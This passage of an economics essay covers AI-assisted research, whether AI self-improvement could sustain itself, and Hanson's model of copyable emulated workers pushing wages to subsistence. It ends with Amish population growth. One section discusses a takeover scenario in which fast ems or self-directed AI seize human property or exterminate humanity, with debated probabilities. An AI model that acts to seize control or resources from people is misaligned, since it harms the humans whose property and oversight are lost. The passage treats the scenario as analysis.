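The formula may be too pessimistic about scanning, because much of it is routine. Once the methods exist, a society that invents nothing new could still use them. It could run 1,600 microscopes for ten years, or 160 for a hundred, since fixed tissue can be stored. It could probably also afford the $86 billion cost. In Hanson's central case, the economy sixty years after the peak is still about a fifth larger than today's, and the cost would be less than 0.1% of a year's output. Two hundred years after the peak, the cost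 would be about 0.4% of a year's output.

But such a society would have to keep making advanced chips and microscopes, and the price per neuron would stop falling once people stopped finding better methods. If it stopped at $100, mapping a human brain would cost about 7% of a year's world output sixty years after the peak, and more than a third after two hundred years.

The rules of learning would be the hardest part to finish, since nobody knows which measurements would reveal them. Finding them requires discovery, which slows down in Hanson's model. A society could therefore map a human brain completely and still be unable to make an emulation of it learn.

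## Whether AI below human level could keep innovation going

AI already does part of the work of research. If it takes over a growing part, innovation could continue with fewer people long before any machine can do every job. That depends mainly on how well machines can substitute for researchers. Hanson and Jones, by contrast, both assume that innovation depends on the number of people until machines can replace them.

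### How fast machine input would have to grow

Let research effort be

*E* = *M*^*θ* × *N*^(1−*θ*),

where *M* is machine input, *N* is the number of human researchers, and *θ* is the machines' share, between 0 and 1. The growth rate of effort is then *θ* times the growth rate of *M*, plus 1 − *θ* times the growth rate of *N*.

Suppose *N* falls by 1% a year and *θ* is 0.2. The loss of researchers lowers effort by 0.8% a year, so machine input must grow by 0.8/0.2, or 4% a year, to hold effort constant. Income growth would still slow, because ideas get harder to find. On the estimates Jones uses, long-run income growth is a third of effort growth, so income growth of 1% a year requires effort to grow by 3% a year. Machine input must then grow by (3 + 0.8)/0.2, or 19% a year.

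| Machines' share (*θ*) | Machine growth that holds effort constant | Machine growth that sustains 1% income growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 19% a year | 79% a year |
| 0.1 | 9% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 7% |

AI computing power is growing faster than any of these rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, a machine share of just over 3% would sustain 1% income growth. But many of these chips are used to serve customers, not for research, and the growth can't last. Wiblin's figure of about 20% annual growth in the machines that print advanced chips may be a better guide to the longer run. At that rate, the machine share would have to be 20% to sustain the same income growth.

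The machines' share of research effort varies widely between fields. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of effort equals its share of spending. The machines' share is large at AI companies, where one estimate puts researchers' pay at only about a third of the cost of developing a model. In a field that spends 1% of its budget on AI, a 3.3-fold increase in computing would raise research effort by only about 1%.

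Over several decades, the machines also have to get cheaper. If income per person rises by 1% a year while population falls by 1%, total output stays constant. A fixed share of that output can buy 19% more machine input each year only if the price of that input halves roughly every four years. Computing prices have fallen this fast in the past, but only with ever more research on chips. If machines stopped getting cheaper, spending on them would eventually shrink along with the economy, and research effort would shrink too. Hanson's limit would then return, though at a higher level.

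### When the slowest task sets the pace

In the equation above, enough machines can make up for any shortage of people. Real research may be less flexible. An AI that designs a million possible drugs is of little use to a laboratory with only two chemists to test them. A more general equation allows for this:

*E* = (*θM*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)*N*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

*ρ* determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. As *ρ* approaches zero, the elasticity approaches 1 and the equation reduces to the first one. When the elasticity is below 1, each input is of limited use without the other. The next table shows research effort as a multiple of its starting level when the number of researchers stays constant and *θ* is 0.2.

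| Increase in machine input | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| 10-fold | 1.08 | 1.22 | 1.58 | 2.05 |
| 100-fold | 1.08 | 1.25 | 2.51 | 7.84 |
| Unlimited | 1.08 | 1.25 | no limit | no limit |

Doubling the machines has a similar effect in every column, so we can infer little from modest gains about which column we are in. The columns differ greatly later. With an elasticity of 0.25, even unlimited machines raise effort by only 8%, and a researcher population falling by 1% a year cancels that gain in about seven years.

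In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat research as a large set of tasks divided between machines and people. They think an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1 is the natural case, partly because with an elasticity above 1, accumulating machines alone would have made growth explode. In that case, a single round of automation raises the level of research but not its long-run growth rate, whereas with an elasticity of exactly 1 it would raise the growth rate permanently.

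At the GovAI webinar, Ben Jones pointed out that computers have improved very quickly for decades, yet economic growth has not accelerated. He argued that growth depends on whatever is essential but hard to improve. For example, a faster computer can plan a route more quickly, but the trip still takes about as long as it used to.

### Handing over more tasks each year

Giving machines new tasks differs from adding more machines to tasks they already do, because it frees researchers to work on other tasks. If machines take over half of the tasks people now do, twice as many researchers can work on each remaining task. If the slowest task alone sets the pace, research then runs twice as fast. Halving the human share of tasks therefore offsets one halving of the population.

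Aghion and colleagues add this effect to Jones's model. If the gain from automation grows at a rate *a* and the number of researchers at a rate *n*, knowledge grows in the long run at

(*a* + *n*)/*β*,

where *β* again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. They had growing or constant numbers of researchers in mind, but we can also use the formula with *n* at −1%. With *β* = 3, *a* must be 1% to offset the loss of people and 4% to keep income growing by 1% a year.

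When the slowest task sets the pace, *a* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At 1% a year, people would still do half of today's research tasks after seventy years, and at 4%, about 6%. The calculation assumes that machines are plentiful for every task they take over and, optimistically, that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first.

At the end of the webinar, Ben Jones said he expects AI to take over research one task at a time, as computers replaced slide rules and machines began to do pipetting in laboratories. He thought each step would let the remaining researchers do more, and that this might be enough to overcome the stagnation in Chad Jones's model. Chad Jones agreed that small improvements could help, but called the outcome "by no means obvious". If the pool of ideas is fixed, he said, AI improves the search for ideas without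 increasing the number available to find.

His objection applies as much to human-level AI as to partial automation. A discussant, the economist Rachael Ngai, raised the more specific problem that improving AI still takes a lot of people. Published papers on AI had roughly quadrupled over the 2010s, and large numbers of students were taking up the subject. A world with a shrinking population would have to keep supplying people for this work until AI could improve without them.

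### AI companies' own figures

AI companies have automated more of their research than anyone else, but most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its staff used chatbots from 2023 for short pieces of code, and since 2025 have had agents that can write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude, the company's AI, now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent came out. Cunningham and colleagues collect several other figures:

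- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times.
- At OpenAI, the share of research computing that goes to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.
- Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

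Spending has also risen. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would come to $150,000, as much as many engineers earn. By the rule about budget shares, AI would already be a sizeable input to OpenAI's research, though OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own models.

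These figures are better evidence of heavy use than of faster research. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%. When METR repeated the trial, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the gain from AI, and that developers were likely getting a larger speed-up than a year earlier.

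METR has also tested AI on real research without human help. Participants in a public contest had made the training of a small language model 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, and that most of this time went into ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the same task and up to $10,000 each to spend. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The test was hard because the models started from an already highly optimised program, but research in Hanson's shrinking world would also involve looking for improvements after the easy ones have been found.

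### From more code to more software

The best evidence on bottlenecks comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows activity after developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

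| Stage of work | Activity as a multiple of its level without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product, because people still have to review the changes, combine them and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, which corresponds to the first column of the earlier table on machine input. They also found that new apps had become more common in most of the four large software marketplaces they studied, but total use of newly launched apps had not increased in any of them.

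The study was observational, and developers who adopt AI may differ from others in ways that matching misses. The data also leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use. The elasticity describes how people worked with the tools of 2022 to 2026, so it could rise as AI learns to review code in addition to writing it. There are already signs of this, as automatic completion alone raised releases by 10%, compared with 30% for all three generations together.

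A 30% gain is small next to the increase in code, but it matters on Hanson's timescale, because the same gain in every field of research would offset about 26 years of a 1% annual decline in the number of researchers. AI probably helps software most, though, so other fields may take a long time to reach even 30%.

### Whether AI progress could sustain itself

AI research is unusual because its product can speed up further research. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI's abilities would keep improving faster and faster without extra people or computers. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.

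In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort seems to bring about 1% more efficiency in the long run. Raising a model's score by one point requires algorithms about 15% more efficient. The loop of AI improving AI research can therefore sustain itself only if one extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, which is enough to gain the next point.

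Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over that period, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9%, compounded. If they only became twice as productive, the gain was about 4% per point. They would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold.

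AI progress can continue even if self-improvement falls short of the threshold, because a weaker loop still multiplies the effect of outside inputs. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a return of 9% per point would more than double the long-run algorithmic progress that a given growth in people and computers produces. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which presents a similar model, also finds that rapid progress can happen without self-amplification. But with a loop below the threshold, progress would still fade if a shrinking economy reduced the people and computers available for AI research.

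The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. They are very uncertain about the threshold, partly because some improvements in algorithms work only with more computing power. Their estimate is reasonable evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining by mid-2026, but weak evidence about whether it will be by 2030.

### Which fields would lag

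Even a self-sustaining loop might improve AI mainly at tasks whose results it can easily check. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress in software, games and mathematics, where a computer can easily test an answer and try again. The OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture in discrete geometry is an example, because mathematicians can check such an argument line by line, and a program can check it too if someone writes it in a formal language.

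Only some results in biology are easy to check. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and in 2020 it did very well in a contest whose organisers compared predictions with laboratory measurements they hadn't yet published. That was a strong test of the predictions, but it takes clinical trials to show whether a drug that fits one of those proteins would help patients.

In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise an analysis in which Ben Jones reaches the same conclusion for research as a whole. Physical experiments, regulatory approval and the time people take to adopt new things would limit the speed of innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited. AI that can do many research tasks fairly well would therefore help more than AI that does a few brilliantly.

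A long wait doesn't always mean less innovation. An eight-year drug trial delays each drug by eight years, but companies can run many trials at once. The delay matters much more when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If engineers need ten years to build and test each version of a new power plant, they can test only seven in seventy years, unless good simulations let them skip some. Plant breeders have a milder form of this problem, because they must wait for each generation of a crop to grow.

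Experiments that need many people are the harder problem as the population shrinks. Clinical trials need patients and nurses, and power plants need builders. AI that can't do physical work would leave these jobs to a shrinking workforce, so medicine, energy, transport and construction would probably lag furthest behind. Robots could change this, but robots that can do most of this work would bring us close to human-level AI. AI companies also face some of the same limits. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

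### How far the deadline would move

The next table applies Hanson's formula to his central case to show how much a lasting gain in research effort would be worth. It assumes that the gain starts now and applies to all innovation. The last column gives the arrival date of a technology that needs 72 years' worth of innovation, the amount implied by the latest survey date for AI that can do every occupation.

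| Innovation from a given size of economy | Total years' worth still to come | Arrival of a technology 72 years' worth away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As before | 73 | 2312 |
| 1.3 times | 81 | 2154 |
| 2 times | 95 | 2094 |
| 4 times | 118 | 2062 |

A gain of 30% adds only eight years' worth of progress to the total, but it brings this technology forward by more than 150 years. Technologies near the limit are sped up most, because the last few years' worth of progress take so long in a shrinking economy. If human-level AI requires much more progress than this technology, the gain may not be enough. Hanson's own date of 2150 implies about 124 years' worth, more than even a fourfold gain would allow.

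For AI that stays well below human level, a lasting gain of between 1.3 and 2 times seems reasonable, which would add roughly 8 to 22 years' worth of innovation. The lower end is more likely if much innovation comes from ordinary work instead of research, as in Jones's simple model, because AI has so far changed ordinary work much less than research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

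Partial automation should help AI research more than most fields, which makes human-level AI more likely to arrive before the pause. Some forecasters have probably already allowed for this in their dates, so we shouldn't count the whole benefit again. As a rough judgement, partial automation lowers the chance that neither human-level AI nor emulation arrives in time from about one in eight to about one in ten.

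Partial automation could remove the deadline only if it kept advancing. To keep income growing by 1% a year, machines would have to take over around 4% of the remaining research tasks every year, including tasks in laboratories and on building sites. Programming has probably been automated faster than this recently, but nobody has measured the pace across research as a whole. If machines kept up the 4% rate until the 2090s, people would be doing about one research task in seventeen, and AI would be close to human level in research anyway.

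## What copyable workers would do to wages and population

If human-level AI or brain emulation arrives before innovation stops, innovation and the supply of workers will no longer depend on how many children people have. Factories could build computers for a million new workers in less time than it takes to raise one child. The number of workers could therefore grow faster than output, which is the general condition for Malthusian dynamics.

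### Why copying pushes wages down

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) makes the argument using the example of a contract lawyer who has become an emulation, which he called an "upload". Someone offers to lend the money for a computer that would run a copy of her. She doesn't particularly want a copy, but she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. For that, the copy must earn enough to pay its running costs, repay the loan and have the standard of living she considers the minimum.

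Even if most emulated lawyers refused such an offer, a few willing ones could supply as many copies as the market would take. They would keep accepting loans until the wage fell to the lowest that any of them would work for, and lawyers with a higher minimum would lose their jobs. Hanson concludes that a large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. Other trades would follow as lenders paid for training, since $10 million of training costs only $10 per worker when spread over a million copies.

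Lenders would look for capable people with modest wants, because such people are the most likely to repay. Copies inherit the original's values much more reliably than children inherit their parents', so most of the population would soon share the values of the few people most willing to work for low pay. Hanson expects competition to eliminate only spending that doesn't pay for itself, so copies wouldn't become as poor as possible. A family of copies that spent enough on rest and new skills to keep its earnings up would grow, while one that multiplied recklessly would run out of money.

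In Malthus's theory, population grows because people want sex and families. Bill Woolsey, a reader of the economics website Econlib (2016), asked what would replace that drive for ems, since it isn't obvious that anyone would want as many of them as possible. In Hanson's argument, profit replaces it, and people would keep making copies until another one was no longer profitable.

### An illustrative economy

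Suppose that workers earn $60,000 a year and that a copy can do the same work for a running cost of $10,000. Capital (machines and buildings) receives a third of all income, and for now its quantity stays constant. These figures are only for illustration. Writing *K* for capital and *L* for the number of workers, human and copied, output is proportional to

*K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3).

The wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is proportional to (*K*/*L*)^(1/3). If capital (*K*) stays constant, the wage halves each time the workforce (*L*) grows eightfold. It falls to a sixth of its starting level when the workforce is 6³, or 216, times as large. That takes 7.75 doublings, or about eight months if the workforce doubles every month.

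| Months | Workforce (multiple) | Wage | Output and capital income (multiple) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | $60,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | $30,000 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | $15,000 | 16 |
| 7.75 | 216 | $10,000 | 36 |

The economy ends up 36 times as large, but output per worker falls to a sixth of its original level. Slower copying delays the fall in wages but doesn't prevent it. Wages would reach running cost in about eight years if the workforce doubled every year, or in 56 years if it grew by 10% a year.

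### When capital grows too

Capital wouldn't stay constant for long, especially with its income rising 36-fold. The wage depends on capital per worker, so if machines and buildings doubled every month along with the workforce, the wage would stay at $60,000. If they doubled only every two months, the wage would fall to $10,000 in 15.5 months instead of 7.75.

At first, though, investors would put their money into copies rather than machines. Suppose a copy needs a $50,000 computer and $5,000 a year of electricity and upkeep, and investors initially earn 10% on everything they own. Interest on the computer adds another $5,000 a year, which gives the running cost of $10,000. At a wage of $60,000, the copy earns $55,000 after electricity and upkeep, a 110% return on the computer. As the copies multiply, the wage falls and machines become scarce, which raises the return on machines. If we ignore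 wear, the two returns meet at about 46%, when the wage is about $28,000. From then on, investors build both, and the wage stays at that level while the economy grows.

In this version, the wage still equals the cost of running a copy, but that cost has risen from $10,000 to $28,000 because investors who can earn 46% on machines demand the same return on computers. The example with constant capital therefore exaggerates how far wages fall. Cheaper computers would lower wages further, but less than proportionally. If the computer and its upkeep both cost a tenth as much, the wage would settle at about $12,300.

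Land is different because investors can't make more of it. If land receives a tenth of all income, the wage falls slowly even when capital keeps up with the workforce. The workforce would have to grow by a factor of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, for the wage to fall to a sixth of its starting level. That is 26 doublings, compared with 13 if land receives a fifth of income. A small land share could therefore keep wages above running cost through a lot of growth. Wages would fall sooner if copies needed a lot of space or energy and had no good substitute for them, because landowners' share of income would then rise as land became scarcer.

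### How fast an economy of copies might grow

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson adds machine workers to a standard growth model. In the model, each job is more valuable when other jobs are done well, so while machines do only a few jobs, they raise human wages, as they mostly have since the Industrial Revolution. Once machines can do people's jobs more cheaply, wages fall along with the price of computers.

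Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years and that investors' required return stays constant. Under these assumptions, world output grows 4.3% a year before machine workers arrive and 45% a year afterwards, doubling about every 18 months. Wages halve every two years, so the number of machine workers must double about every ten months.

In a more realistic version, machines take over jobs gradually. People's advantage over computers varies by job, and Hanson supposes that it is three times as large in a job that is fairly hard to automate as in one that is fairly easy. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years. By his equations, output per person would rise 2.25-fold over those years, while human wages would fall by a quarter.

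The model's growth rates are much less reliable than its prediction of which way wages will move. In another version of the model, where technology improves with experience, lowering the human share of income from 25% to 24.1% cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to just over one. A model this sensitive to a small change can't predict a growth rate. Hanson also cited his own extrapolation of past growth, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every year or two, but this hasn't happened.

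Hanson goes much further in *The Age of Em*, suggesting that the world economy might double every few weeks, though for most of the book he assumes it doubles every month. He notes that a 3D printer can make about half of its own parts in three days, and that economic growth sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, replied on Econlib that hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent such growth, including zoning laws, scarce resources and any essential task that ems did badly. Hanson objected in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have said the same before farming or industry. Caplan answered that an economy doubling every month would keep running into new obstacles, and he called a one-in-a-million chance of such growth generous, even if ems existed.

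Caplan has the better case about monthly doubling, though one in a million seems too low a probability for it. A printer that makes half of its parts is weak evidence of how fast an economy could build mines, power stations and chip factories, and two past accelerations are a very small sample. Wages would fall whoever is right, as long as copies are cheaper than people and free to multiply. Slower growth would mainly give people more time to adjust.

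### Copies, human workers and owners

A copy's wage, a human worker's wage and the income of people who own capital could move in different directions. In the example, output per worker starts at $90,000, of which the average worker earns $60,000 in wages. If workers own all the capital equally, each also receives the other $30,000 as income from capital. The next table shows what happens if each person keeps the same capital holding.

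| Yearly income | At the start | Capital constant | Capital grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wage of a copy | none yet | $10,000 | $28,000 |
| Human wage for the same work | $60,000 | $10,000 | $28,000 |
| Income from the average holding of capital | $30,000 | $1,080,000 | $138,000 |

The average person becomes much richer in both cases, but someone who lives entirely on wages becomes poorer. To avoid losing income, a worker would need to own about 5% of the average holding if capital stayed constant, and about 30% if it grew. Many people own less than that. In 1994, Hanson advised people to prepare by owning a wide range of assets, including by selling shares in their future wages.

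A human wage could also stay above a copy's if people preferred human service for some jobs. Hanson considers a case in which human-only jobs keep 5% of world income, compared with the 25% that labour receives at the start of his model. Human wages would then grow with the economy, which would double every 27 months. On those figures, the drop from 25% to 5% would first cut wages to a fifth of their earlier level, and they would take between five and six years to recover.

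After talking with Hanson, Caplan wrote in *What the Future Holds* that they agreed almost completely. Wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, but humans would live far better because they would own land, capital and the robots. He summed this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who argued that larger populations grow richer.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, are less confident that people would share in the gains. They note that better technology raises wages only if firms want more workers at the old wage. In the long run, an improvement always helps workers if the return that investors require stays the same. In the example, that return rises from 10% to 46%, so this guarantee doesn't apply. More saving wouldn't lower the return, because investors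 would build more copies along with more machines.

Owners of capital in this situation receive an unearned windfall. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that governments could tax part of it without discouraging much useful activity, and could leave everyone better off. That works only where the winners and losers live in the same country. Many developing countries depend on cheap labour and natural resources. AI could reduce demand for both, and no world government exists to compensate these countries. Korinek and Stiglitz see a risk that they will fall back into Malthusian dynamics.

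This could happen without the human population growing. Copies would compete with people for land and energy, and people with little property might have fewer children long before anyone went hungry. But people who kept a constant share of an economy growing 45% a year couldn't have children fast enough to use up their income growth, since world population has never grown by much more than 2% a year.

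### Workers that are not people

The argument about wages applies to AI as well as to ems, but an AI's "wage" is a rental price that a company pays to the software's owner. Competition pushes this price towards the cost of the computers and electricity, and no one has to live on it. Caplan says that robots without mental states cannot consume wages. If AI systems have no interests, meaning that nothing is good or bad for them, an economy could run a trillion copies at cost and have no poor people in it.

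An em would probably have interests if the person it copied did, although philosophers disagree about this. It would also have human needs that affect its work, such as rest and company. Hanson's lawyer can turn down an offer, so em wages might stop falling at the lowest level that capable people would accept. An AI with no wish to refuse work would set no such minimum. Engineers can also keep redesigning AI to use less computing, while the creators of an em must reproduce most of a brain. Human-level AI might therefore push human wages lower than ems would, while raising fewer questions about the workers' welfare.

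Ems might not stay so human. One of Caplan's readers thought that anyone able to emulate a brain would also know how to remove its self-awareness and keep its intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a separate part of the brain that could be removed while the rest kept working. He is probably right about the first ems, since emulating a mind doesn't require understanding it.

### Limits on copying

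In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to Hanson, the computer engineer Wei Dai lists ways the future might avoid incomes near subsistence. The list covers populations of any kind, and several of its scenarios depend on someone restricting reproduction.

A country that restricted copying would give up a lot of output. In the example with constant capital, if a country set a minimum wage of $30,000 for copies, copying would stop when the workforce had grown eightfold and output fourfold. A neighbour without the law would end up with 36 times the original output, which would give it nine times as much as the first country to spend on anything, including weapons. Hanson thinks a ban in one country would only delay the outcome, because another country would develop the technology. He thinks a tax on copies would be better.

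A world government could remove this competition by enforcing population control everywhere. Wei Dai calls such a single power a "singleton". But it wouldn't necessarily want high wages. In the example, one company that owned every copy and wanted the largest profit would keep copying until the workforce was 64 times as large and the wage was $15,000, only 50% above the running cost. To keep wages much higher, the ruler would have to care about wages for their own sake.

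Enforcement would also have to be very good. One illegal copy that doubled every month would become a billion in two and a half years if it could find enough computers. Governments might do better to control the supply of advanced chips. A commenter on Wei Dai's post compares limits on reproduction to those in the human body. Most cells stop dividing long before they run out of food because other cells signal them to stop, and the immune system kills most of those that don't. The body shows that such control is possible, though it sometimes fails and causes cancer.

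Wei Dai also considers strong defences that would let a country limit its own population and keep invaders and migrants out. Hanson accepts that the typical person in such a country could have a high income, but says this wouldn't raise the world's median, which his prediction is about. Wei Dai objects that average income may matter more. The choice of measure is important for copyable workers. In the example with constant capital, humans are fewer than one in 200 workers at the end, so the median worker is a copy earning $10,000, however much the human owners receive.

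### Routes that don't need a ban

In another of Wei Dai's scenarios, nations compete for power. A country that spent too much on raising people and too little on machines would fall behind, so successful countries would limit their populations. Hanson told him to learn more growth theory. The example with growing capital gives a better answer. Investors in that example already choose the most profitable mix of copies and machines, and the wage still equals running cost, because a country can have a high total income without a high wage for each worker.

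Faster growth wouldn't keep wages up either if copies could multiply even faster. In Hanson's model, wages keep falling even though output grows by 45% a year. Wars and disasters, which Wei Dai also lists, kept human wages up for generations after the Black Death. But if a war destroyed nine tenths of all copies and the rest doubled every ten months, the population would recover in about three years.

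Ideas that persuade people to spend money on things other than reproduction have worked well so far, and may partly explain today's low birth rates. Hanson asks why having children can't also be a good way to spread an idea. His point is stronger for ems, because a copy starts with all the original's beliefs. A belief that encouraged copying would spread with every new copy, while one that discouraged it would have to spread by persuading others.

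Owners might also choose not to maximise output. Woolsey thought that biological humans, if they were in charge, would have no reason to let so many resources go to more ems. They might prefer parks, or a smaller number of well-paid copies. If owners simply bought less, there would be less work for copies, but each would still earn only its running cost as long as anyone was free to make more. To raise the wage, all owners would have to limit how many copies they made, either voluntarily or by law.

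An enforced limit on copying is therefore the most plausible way to keep copies' wages above subsistence, probably through control of hardware and with agreement among the main powers. Human incomes depend much more on ownership than on any of these limits.

### Whether people would keep their property

Hanson's "reasonable hope" is that humans would live on their investments, as retirees do. He argues that we don't kill retired people and take their savings partly because that would threaten the laws that protect everyone else's property, and partly because we know and like many of them. In 1994 he recommended letting emulations live, trade and borrow alongside ordinary people, since rebellions are more common among groups that live apart or in slavery.

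Caplan answered that fast ems would live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and a hundred generations passed in a year, the chance of seizure that year would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the em era, which might last a year or two. After a public debate, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant 30% at most.

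Caplan's result depends heavily on a number he made up. If the chance per generation were 0.05%, the chance for the year would be only 5%. He also assumes the risk is the same in every generation, although property rights that had survived fifty generations would probably be safer than new ones. But he is right that a promise that holds for decades among humans might have to last for millennia of em history, and that people would be too slow to notice trouble and respond. Human-level AI would pose a similar problem if it ran fast and acted for itself.

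Caplan doesn't expect a revolt, because he thinks people would choose the most docile minds to copy and treat them as slaves. If so, according to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book are wrong. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviewed research on slavery and found no reason to expect that all ems would be slaves. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called that review too quick and some of its statements wrong. The details of em society are very uncertain in any case. Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, notes that Hanson himself puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

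### Whether life at subsistence would be worth living

Hanson argues that poor ems could have good lives. They would work most of the time, but they needn't suffer hunger, illness or physical exhaustion, and software could provide excellent entertainment very cheaply. Since nearly everyone would be poor, poverty would be less shameful. They could look forward to a comfortable retirement. He adds that almost all animals and most people in history have lived near subsistence. He also argues that someone who agrees to be copied presumably prefers several poorer lives to one richer life, as parents do when they spend their money on children.

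The comparison with history doesn't reassure Caplan, who says parents who learned that their child would earn a subsistence wage would take no comfort in hearing that most of their ancestors had too. He also doubts that employers would treat ems well. Unlike free workers, ems might be unable to leave an employer who hurt them, and threats needn't prevent difficult work, since Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard while fearing execution. Employers could also test copies of a mind to learn exactly what it could do, then punish any copy that fell short.

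Hanson replies that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work. He says ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that nobody thinks torture would make those people more productive. Caplan thinks it would if they couldn't quit. One weapons programme is weak evidence for Caplan's view, since the scientists may also have worked for patriotism, status and interest in the physics. But Hanson's evidence comes largely from workers who can leave, so it isn't a good guide to how workers who can't leave would respond.

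Consent is the more serious problem for Hanson's argument. The original person agrees before the copy exists, and lenders choose the people who demand the least, so the person who agrees may be unusually optimistic or eager to work. A copy that later changed its mind would need the right to stop working and enough money to use that right. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates might steal a copy, make millions more from it, and torture them into working in secret.

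Competition determines how much an em can cost, but it doesn't determine how pleasant the em's life is. Employers will pay to keep ems contented if that makes them work better, in which case subsistence might be quite comfortable. But if frightened ems work as well for less money, only law or conscience would protect them.

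## What follows if innovation stops first

If neither human-level AI nor brain emulation arrives in time, the pause lasts until population recovers. Hanson expects that recovery to come from small religious groups with large families, which would replace everyone else. His examples in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* are Orthodox Jews and the Amish, a Christian community in North America that avoids much modern technology.

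### Why Hanson expects isolated groups to take over

Hanson argues in *Bow To Our Future Overlords* that low fertility is part of a culture that now covers most of the world, and that groups in close contact with it come to share its habits. Even nations with very different cultures have grown more alike over the last few centuries. So a group can keep having large families only if it isolates itself to a degree few have managed. The Amish restrict cars, phones and outside schools partly because these bring members into contact with outsiders.

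Rejecting technology makes a group poorer and weaker while others innovate. Hanson argues that this disadvantage would shrink once innovation stopped and large-scale production declined. He compares these groups to the early Christians, who he says outbred the rest of the Roman Empire. The comparison is loose, because Christianity also won many converts. The Amish gain few converts, according to the *Amish Population Profile 2026* from Elizabethtown College's Young Center.

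Hanson admits that such groups would have to run a whole economy and defend it, even though some, like the Amish, are pacifists. He also admits that some might assimilate, and that the majority might force groups to change while they were still small. If no group succeeds, he expects humanity to die out.

### How long a recovery would take

A group of 400,000 people must double 14.3 times to reach eight billion. That takes about 290 years if it doubles every 20 years, and about 360 years if it doubles every 25.

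The Young Center estimates that there were 421,200 Amish in June 2026 and says that their number doubles about every 20 years. Its figures suggest that growth has slowed a little. Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* quotes the center's estimates of 177,910 people in 2000 and 410,955 in 2025, which imply a doubling time of 21 years. The doubling time was 22 years from 2017 to 2026 and would be 28 at last year's growth rate, though a single year's estimate is unreliable.

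The doubling time depends on how many children women have and how many of those children stay in the group. With *F* children per woman and generations of *G* years, as in the earlier formula for halving times, and a share *r* of children who stay, it is

*G* × ln 2 / ln(*rF*/2.1).

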